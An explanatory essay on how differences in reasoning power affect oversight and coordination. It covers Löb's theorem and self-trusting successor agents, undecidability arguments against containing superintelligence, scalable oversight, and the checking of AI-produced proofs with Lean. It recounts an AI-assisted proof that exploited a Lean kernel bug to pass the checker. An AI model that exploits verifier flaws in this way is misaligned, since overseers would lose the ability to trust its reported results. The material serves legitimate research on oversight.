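# How differences in reasoning power between agents break coordination and oversight

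## What it means for one agent to reason better than another

Agents that act together, or that judge each other's work, often differ in how well they reason. A grandmaster sees more in a chess position than a beginner does, and a language model can write a proof that its user could never have found. Two claims recur in work on such differences by logicians, game theorists and AI safety researchers. The first is that a weaker reasoner cannot vouch in advance for a stronger one. The second is that even equally strong reasoners fail to act together when their starting assumptions differ slightly. Whether either claim is true depends on which sense of "stronger", "vouch" or "fail" is used.

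### Four kinds of reasoning power

Reasoning power is what an agent can work out. It covers at least four quantities, and an agent can have a lot of one but little of another.

A machine that proves theorems works in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference that generate theorems from them. The machine's proof strength is the range of statements that its system can prove, however long the proofs take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes several standard systems of arithmetic that differ in proof strength. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Adding the principle of induction for every formula of the language gives the stronger Peano arithmetic, or PA. Second-order arithmetic, whose variables also range over properties of numbers, is much stronger still. Gödel's second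 incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the sentence "PA is consistent" to PA therefore yields a stronger system, and the same step can be repeated on each new system without end.

Suppose two machines reason from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), and one runs a thousand times faster. The faster machine will find more theorems in a given time, but the slower one could eventually prove anything the faster one can. The two differ in computing resources (time, memory, hardware) but have the same proof strength.

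A slow machine can prove some theorems sooner than a fast one if it has stronger axioms. Gödel showed in 1936 that stronger axioms shorten some proofs enormously. Consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof in PA of fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. PA can prove it by going through every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof, but any PA proof of it needs at least a googolplex symbols. With the extra axiom that PA is consistent, a few lines are enough, because a shorter proof in PA would let PA prove a contradiction. The slow machine with this axiom finishes quickly, while the fast machine without it never finishes in practice.

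Game theorists often treat limited computing resources as a tendency to err. In *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021), a player has a resource allowance β and picks each action with a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(βU), where U is the action's payoff. If two actions pay 1 and 0 and have equal prior probabilities, the player picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

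The same model has a second parameter, the player's order of reasoning, which is how far the player carries the thought "I think that you think". An agent of order 0 ignores the other's thinking, and an agent of order k, as *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines it, assumes that its partner is of order k-1. A route planner that searches the roads of a whole continent but ignores how other drivers choose their routes has order 0. A child who avoids hiding sweets in the cupboard that her brother always searches first has order 1. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports that higher orders correlate with general cognitive ability in people, but a person with greater ability may still reason at a lower order. An observer cannot always infer an agent's order from its behaviour, because in many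 standard games a given order does not correspond to one distinctive action, according to *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026).

General capability, the loosest of the four, is how well an agent does across a wide range of tasks. It has a statistical basis in language models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. But several factors drawn from a model's other scores predicted its score on tests of paid professional work slightly better than one general index did. This advantage held for the linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed for tree-based ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale but acknowledges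 that one model may lead in coding and trail in handling images.

Why one number works so well is an open question. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent one in a second, smaller component of the data. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on this component because they are good at carrying out computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

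If reasoning consists of partly separate abilities, an overseer can be weaker than an agent overall but stronger at the task it is supervising. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) therefore gives each model one Elo score, a rating that rises with its win rate, for general ability and others for its skill in particular oversight games. Strategic skill also seems to be partly separate from general capability. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked twelve models by their play in freshly generated betting games, and the ranking predicted strength in new games even after controlling for general capability.

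### Predicting, certifying and checking

A chess novice cannot predict a champion's next move but can recognize checkmate when the champion delivers it. So predicting what an agent will do is different from recognizing that it has done well. Knowing in advance that it will do well is harder than recognizing success afterward.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a short argument about prediction and names it after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could foresee every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot foresee them all. The argument fails in very simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where both sides can know the best play. A reader of the entry also objects that a person with paper and enough patience could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and obtain its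 moves. That is correct, and it makes the principle a claim about computing resources, since the person has the program but lacks the time to run it by hand.

An onlooker who cannot predict a chess player's moves may still know a good deal about the result. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from the probabilities that the onlooker assigns to Deep Blue's moves. At every turn she has the same expectations about both machines' moves, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks strange to her, it is probably good for a reason she missed, whereas a strange move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

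Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program searched through possible continuations, which gave them what Arbital's *Vingean reflection* calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it would try to win. Certifying a reasoner means going further and establishing in advance that whatever it concludes will be true or safe. Such a guarantee has the form "for every action b, if the agent takes b, then b is safe", so nobody needs to know which b the agent will take. An agent that builds a successor smarter than itself would need this guarantee. In a technical report presented in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser does not respect the limit on how well an agent can predict a smarter one. They instead study agents that reason about their successors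 by formal proof, though they grant that real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone. Certifying a prover means establishing its soundness, the property that everything it proves is true, and Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about its own soundness.

Checking an answer requires much less than finding one. The checker only has to establish that a particular conclusion is right, given some evidence for it. Formal proof is the clearest case, because a mechanical procedure can decide whether a sequence of formulas is a proof in a given system, even though finding the proof may have taken genius. But the checker must be able to use the evidence. A chess novice who knows the rules can see checkmate on the board, but the point of a quiet pawn move may emerge only fifteen moves later, and a champion's word that the move is strong gives the novice nothing to test. A thousand correct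 answers don't guarantee that the next one is correct either, though they may be a good reason to expect it to be.

### Oversight

Oversight here means judging the work of an agent that may know more than the judge. The overseer can be a person or another model. Many writers use the word more broadly. For example, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Their definition covers a senior radiologist who audits a scanning tool's output, whether or not the tool reads scans better than she does.

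AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for different problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, a problem that would exist even if the human were the better reasoner, because her time is scarce. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us", where the difficulty is the difference in ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the later usage, describing less capable systems that oversee more capable ones.

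An overseer who knows less than the agent has nobody to tell her whether she judged correctly. Bowman and colleagues adopt an experimental design called sandwiching, which gets around this problem. The researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end.

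### Three tasks and three ways to fail

Agents that act side by side face other difficulties, which game theorists describe with payoff tables. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats it as the standard solution concept, but a rather weak one, since many games have several equilibria.

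Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face a task of pure coordination.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and nothing in the table favours either. Drivers who each toss a coin will block each other half the time. They need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to act together and works only if both drivers choose it. If matching on one side had a payoff of 10 for each driver and matching on the other a payoff of 1, sensible drivers would surely converge on the 10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the definition of Nash equilibrium alone does not single out that outcome.

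In the Prisoner's Dilemma the trouble is temptation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Failure in this game means mutual defection. Better reasoning does not prevent this, because two flawless reasoners both defect. Talking beforehand does not prevent it either when neither side can enforce a promise.

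In a program game, by contrast, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld calls this arrangement brittle because both programs defect if they differ by a single character.

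Bargainers have both common and opposed interests. Suppose two players can share 10 points if they agree on how to divide them. Each demands 2, 5 or 8 points, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10.

| | Demand 2 | Demand 5 | Demand 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Demand 5** | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria, the even split and the two lopsided ones, and the players rank them differently. Coordination fails only if they reach no deal. An 8–2 split may be unfair, and a stronger reasoner may have engineered it, but it is still an agreement, and it leaves the player with 2 points better off than no deal would.

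### The two claims as theses

The certification thesis restates the first claim in a form that evidence could refute. It is that an agent with less reasoning power of a given kind cannot certify an agent with more of that kind. For proof strength, this is a mathematical statement, and a consistent formal system that proved a stronger system sound would refute it. For general capability, nobody expects a proof, so the thesis has to be about error rates: under any method of oversight, the overseer misses more faults as the capability gap widens. A method that kept missed faults below a fixed level however wide the gap became would refute this version. The novice who recognises mate is not a counterexample, because she has checked one move and has not certified the player who made it.

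The coordination thesis concerns two agents whose assumptions differ in one small respect that an experimenter can name beforehand: an axiom, a convention, or a belief about how the partner reasons. Neither agent has more reasoning power than the other. In the strict form of the thesis, such a pair always ends in mismatch, mutual defection or no deal, so one pair that succeeds is enough to refute it. In the weaker form, such pairs only fail more often than pairs with identical assumptions. Refuting that form takes a comparison on the same task in which they fail no more often.

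## Why a formal reasoner cannot certify a stronger one

When reasoning power means proof strength, it is a theorem that a reasoner cannot certify a stronger one. Logicians had the tools to prove this by 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied it to AI in a 2013 paper about "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it approves building agents very like itself, which approve others in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design could not approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

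### An agent that wants a successor

Suppose a program controls a dam's gates and has the goal of keeping the valley below dry. It reasons in a formal system T that contains arithmetic, and it is considering whether to hand the gates over to a new program. The argument has three premises.

1. The agent acts only on proof. It takes an action b only if T proves the statement "b keeps the valley dry".
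2. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
3. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need a successor.

Because of the third premise, the agent has to reason abstractly about a successor too clever to predict in detail. MIRI calls this Vingean reflection. The agent must approve all the successor's possible actions together. By reading the successor's program, it can prove that the successor will open a gate only after finding a proof in T that this keeps the valley dry. But the agent needs to know that the valley will actually stay dry. To infer this from the existence of a proof, it needs the principle "if T proves P, then P" for every P of the form "action b keeps the valley dry".

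Most people who use T would accept this immediately because they believe its theorems. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how natural the step is with a slightly more elaborate agent. An untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof in T that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is invalid. Its designers can easily see that it will never do worse than the default, because it either takes the default or takes an action that T proves is at least as good, and what T proves is true. To justify a successor by the same argument, the agent has to prove inside T that what T proves is true.

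### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T already proves P. Martin Hugo Löb found it while answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-line proof, which comes down to these steps.

Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then P".

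1. Reasoning inside T, suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. The statement "L is provable" is also provable, because T can verify any proof it has. Putting these together, P is provable.
2. So T proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". With the opening assumption, this becomes "if L is provable, then P".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
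4. Since T has a proof of L, it can prove "L is provable". By step 2, it proves P.

The steps work whether P is true or false. Let P be "opening every gate at once keeps the valley dry". If T proved "if T proves P, then P is true", T would also prove P, and the agent could flood the valley while acting on a valid proof that opening every gate was safe. The same holds for every other action. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a system that proved such statements about itself would also prove that the default is the worst of all possible policies, because every action would be provably at least as good.

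T can still prove "if P is provable, then P" for any P that it has already proved. That is no help to an agent that wants to delegate, because the whole point of a successor is to reach conclusions that the agent hasn't reached. (Löb's theorem also has a constructive use, since it lets some programs that rely on proofs cooperate with each other.)

### From copies to stronger successors

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, which a consistent T does not.

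Now suppose the successor uses a stronger system U, which has all of T's axioms and some more. Any contradiction that follows from T's axioms also follows from U's, and T can prove this. So if T could prove U consistent, it could also prove itself consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. T therefore cannot prove that U is consistent, let alone that everything U proves is true.

The result extends to systems with different axioms, provided they contain enough arithmetic. Suppose T proves "if U proves P, then P" for every P. Whenever U proves some P, T can verify the proof line by line and conclude P, so T proves everything U proves. T also proves that U is consistent, which a consistent U cannot prove. T is therefore strictly stronger than U, so a consistent system can certify only systems strictly weaker than itself.

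This limit depends on proof strength, not speed. A machine that uses T cannot certify even a copy of itself that runs at half the speed, but a slow machine with extra axioms that together state that T is sound can certify a machine that uses T and runs a million times faster.

The result also doesn't depend on the successor's intelligence in the everyday sense. It holds whether the successor finds its proofs by blind search or by something like mathematical genius, as long as it acts only on theorems of T. A successor that T cannot certify may still be reliable, since all the axioms of U may be true.

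### Why trust weakens with each generation

A system can certify weaker ones, so an agent can build successors if each generation gives up some proof strength. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower of systems that allows this. The bottom system, T₀, is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument.

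Each successor in this line lacks the principle that justified building it. For example, the T₆ agent cannot prove T₆ sound, although the T₇ agent that built it could. Designers who want a longer line can start at T₇₀₀, but they have to assume without proof that the top system is sound. An agent that expects to improve itself indefinitely will still run out of levels.

The tower cannot be replaced by an axiom that lets the agent trust any successor with the same axioms, because Löb's theorem makes such a system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how such an agent could go wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent sees no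 harm in waiting. Every later version reasons identically, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot trust its next version in this way, so it presses the button itself. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

A better escape exists for a restricted class of statements. Fallenstein had earlier constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can prove the next sound for claims of the form "for every time t, X holds up to t", where a computer can check each single case. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" can be such a claim if the environment is computable. No system in the sequence can prove everything its predecessor could, but the sequence never ends, so the agent can rewrite itself any number of times. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes one kind of environment in which proof-based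 agents can approve successors similar to themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle, but they described the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed".

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older design that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot approve a new version that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to approve the best possible policy.

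### Trust without proof

The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects the assumption behind all of this, that trusting a reasoner means proving it sound. No reasoner can justify its way of reasoning from first principles, yet people reason with confidence every day. Whether a theorem is true of the world also depends on what its symbols stand for, which the formal system does not determine. A chess program whose rules leave out castling will reach false conclusions about some positions even if its logic is faultless. The essay therefore treats soundness as a belief that the agent holds outside its formal system, tests against experience and revises if it fails. Such an agent would accept a proof in T from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power.

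A critic in the comments asked what the agent is supposed to do with the belief that T is sound. If the agent acts on it, it is reasoning in a larger system, T plus "T is sound". That system can certify agents that use only T, but not agents that also hold the extra belief, so the agent still cannot trust a copy of itself. If the belief is instead "T plus this very belief is sound", the agent is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

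The critic then used the distinction between belief and "alief", a philosopher's word for what a person relies on when acting, whatever she would say if asked. A tourist on a glass floor above a canyon may believe that it is safe but alieve that it is not. A logical agent's aliefs are the axioms on which it acts, and its beliefs are the systems it explicitly endorses. A consistent agent of the simple kind can endorse only systems weaker than the one it acts on. The essay's author agreed with the mathematics but did not think it was an obstacle, because he or she thought an agent needs to rely only on what its subordinate proves in T and can ignore whatever else the subordinate assumes.

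That answer works for only one generation. If the agent relies on T plus "T is sound", and its subordinate acts only on proofs in T, the subordinate can solve problems for the agent but cannot approve a successor of its own, because that would require believing that T is sound. If it acts on that belief anyway, it goes beyond what the agent has agreed to trust. T and T plus "T is sound" are again adjacent levels of the tower. The essay is right that an agent could rely on experience instead, as people do, but a good record does not amount to certification.

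Replacing "prove" with "believe" does not solve the problem either. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logic of ideal belief has the same problem if the believer can consider sentences about its own beliefs. In that logic, a believer never believes a contradiction. The believer also believes this about itself, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because it thinks the "if" part is never true. Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe a contradiction. The standard logic of knowledge has a similar problem because it includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Adding Löb's theorem to that logic implies that the agent knows every statement.

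Defenders of these logics can reply that the logics contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that game theorists already add such sentences when they define common knowledge, roughly as "P, and everybody knows this sentence". The example is weaker than it looks, since logics of knowledge with common knowledge are consistent. The contradiction comes from sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then P". But people can understand those, and a model of a fully reflective reasoner has to handle them. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the contradiction.

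### Probabilities instead of proofs

MIRI's 2015 report on Vingean reflection defended proof-based agents only as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Stuart Armstrong had already noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that Armstrong did not show that such agents can trust their successors, and sketches some results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. According to Fallenstein and Soares, one early probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, still fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based ones.

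*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced a more successful model. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer and sees more proofs. Even if it now gives a statement a low probability, it gives that statement at least 95% on the condition that its future self will give it more than 95%. In this sense the inductor trusts its later self to revise its probabilities for good reasons, although it cannot foresee those reasons.

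Self-referential sentences are the hard case, and the inductor handles them by giving up some precision. Take the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". The sentence is false if the future probability is exactly 0.5, so the inductor assigns it a very low probability conditional on that. If the inductor learns only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. A shorter account of the same theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes this as "limited-precision access" to the future self's beliefs.

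This is an answer to the problem of self-trust, but it does not refute the certification thesis for proof strength. The inductor expects its later conclusions to be accurate on the whole, whereas certification requires ruling out any mistakes. The theorem describes long-run behavior and gives no bound on how soon the inductor's trust becomes reliable. The future self is also the same reasoner with more computing resources, whereas the dam controller might want to hand over to a program with a very different design.

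### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that an agent can assess a proposed successor as it assesses anything else, by estimating how good the results will be. If it estimates as well as people do and shares their values, it will not consistently overrate or underrate the successor. People trust their own judgement to the extent that it has turned out well in the past, without an axiom that tells them to. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn. He adds that an AI with human-level reasoning could work on any remaining problem itself.

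Much of this disagreement depends on how many times an agent will redesign itself. Suppose each redesign carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting the agent's goals. The goals have a 99% chance of being intact after ten redesigns, but only about a 37% chance after a thousand. An agent that expected to redesign itself thousands of times would need far more confidence in each step, and formal proof is an obvious way to get it. Christiano expects tens of important changes, not billions, because ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, by which time the new system can redo most of the earlier design work. He adds that older versions can watch newer ones at work and test them before handing over.

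In 2016, a reviewer assessing the institute's research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sided with Christiano, but saw "a legitimate hole in our understanding" of how to apply mathematical proof to such systems. A commenter on Demski's project proposal *seeking collaborators* suggests a compromise of keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting everything beneath it grow more capable. The designers would then have to justify the top level only once, but the system could never redesign itself completely.

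Christiano gives a convincing reason not to wait for a solution to the Löbian obstacle before building or testing anything. But his argument assumes that the agent already shares its designers' values and makes well-calibrated estimates. A weaker overseer who is unsure of these assumptions cannot use the argument to certify a stronger agent.

### The argument from undecidability

Another mathematical argument reaches a similar-sounding conclusion using the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016; journal version 2021) uses this result to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

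If such a harm detector existed, it could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first simulates M on w, without outside effects, and then harms someone. The new program does harm exactly if M halts on w, so the detector's verdict on it would tell us whether M halts on w. No program can decide this for every M and w, so the detector cannot exist.

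Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which uses the same trick. The new program first simulates M on w and, if M halts, then behaves like some program that has the property. If alignment is such a property, no procedure can decide for every program whether it is aligned.

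The proofs are correct, but they have little to do with differences in reasoning power. A program of a few lines, which nobody would call intelligent, could search for an odd perfect number and open the dam's gates if it found one. To decide whether that program will ever flood the valley, a verifier would have to settle whether an odd perfect number exists, which mathematicians failed to do for centuries. A more capable verifier would not remove the limit, because no program, even a superintelligent one, can decide the halting problem for all programs.

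The word "all" is also essential. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about controlling AI, grants that Alfonseca and colleagues establish their result "only for arbitrary programs". Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer in every case. A particular program may still have a simple proof of safety, just as anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will halt, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

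Engineers can therefore choose to build programs that they know how to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They observe that one can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and they want designers to guarantee alignment through the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. They also want every AI to halt after finitely many steps. If the designer fixes the number of steps in advance and the number of possible inputs is finite, a checker could in principle try every case, although there might be far too many in practice.

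Self-modifying programs are harder to verify because their code may change after an engineer examines it. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every modification should carry its own proof. The verifier then only has to check each proof as it arrives, and does not need to certify in advance whatever produces the modifications, which could be a language model of any ability.

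## How a weak checker can verify a strong reasoner's answer

Amin proposes that the verifier receive a proof with each self-modification. She then avoids the Löbian obstacle, because she only has to check that each line follows from earlier lines or from axioms she accepts, and then believe the last line.

The dam controller could therefore open a gate on the advice of a program it would never put in charge of the gates, as long as the advice came with a proof in T. If the adviser instead reasons in a stronger system U and its proof uses an axiom that T lacks, the controller can still confirm that the proof is valid in U. But this gives it no reason to open the gate unless it also accepts the axiom. Checking can therefore make up for a difference in computing resources or ingenuity, but not for a difference in proof strength.

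### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer with much less work than it took to find. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a certificate on social media that he had found with the AI model Fable. It disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send points to points. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so it never sends two points to the same place.

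Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's map, which sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers school algebra can put (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) into the map and get (0, 2, 0) both times. The Jacobian determinant takes longer to work out, but Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it is −2 everywhere. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and in every higher dimension. A reader can check this by doing the arithmetic, without judging how clever or honest Fable is.

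NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. If P equaled NP, finding an answer of this kind would never be drastically harder than checking it. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that one standard NP problem needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. But Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this does not make P equal to NP.

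A certificate often works for only one of the two possible answers to a question. Two points and a formula were enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but establishing it would have taken a proof, because the conjecture covers infinitely many maps and no list of examples could include them all.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides bounds the diameter of every polytope. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration to try to prove or disprove it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by an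 internal model.

Unlike Alpöge's, this counterexample is too large to check by writing it out. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts relays an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. The certificate has to be the proof itself, which fills a 57-page paper. Huiberts, a specialist in the field, had not looked at the paper when the post went up, but believed the result because it came with a proof in Lean.

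Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check every step. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and it checks a proof the same way whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote it. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imported libraries. Three standard axioms are harmless. A reader can use Lean to list every axiom a proof uses, and this list also exposes gaps, because Lean records any missing step as an extra axiom.

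The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs by someone trying to cheat, and recommends a stricter procedure for both. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, and runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

Even then, the reader has to trust that the kernels have no bug in common and that Lean's logic is sound. In July 2026 the Lean kernel turned out to have a serious bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited the bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction,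 and the developers had a fix within an hour. The release notes for The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) add that the exploit worked even with comparator. An independent kernel did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers make such failures less likely but don't rule them out.

People must also judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the formal definition of an edge accidentally left out some of a polytope's edges. Walks between corners would become longer, and the kernel would accept a valid proof about the wrong graph. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks for AI theorem provers leave this problem out because they supply the formal statement. Reading the statement and its definitions still requires expertise,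 but it is usually much less work than reading the proof.

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it in a stricter sense, through a correspondence that is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the Lean theorem with the six papers released alongside it. The theorem states that the conjecture is false, which requires only one exception. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, and the Lean proof does not cover this. It also does not verify the argument in the main paper, which uses a different method to show that the new spaces are exceptions. Other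 results in OpenAI's repository have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that some of these "could have issues" (quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

### Interactive proofs

A verifier can sometimes question a prover to confirm an answer that has no known short certificate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, which formalize this exchange, in 1985. The verifier has limited computing resources but can make random choices, and the prover has unlimited resources but may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

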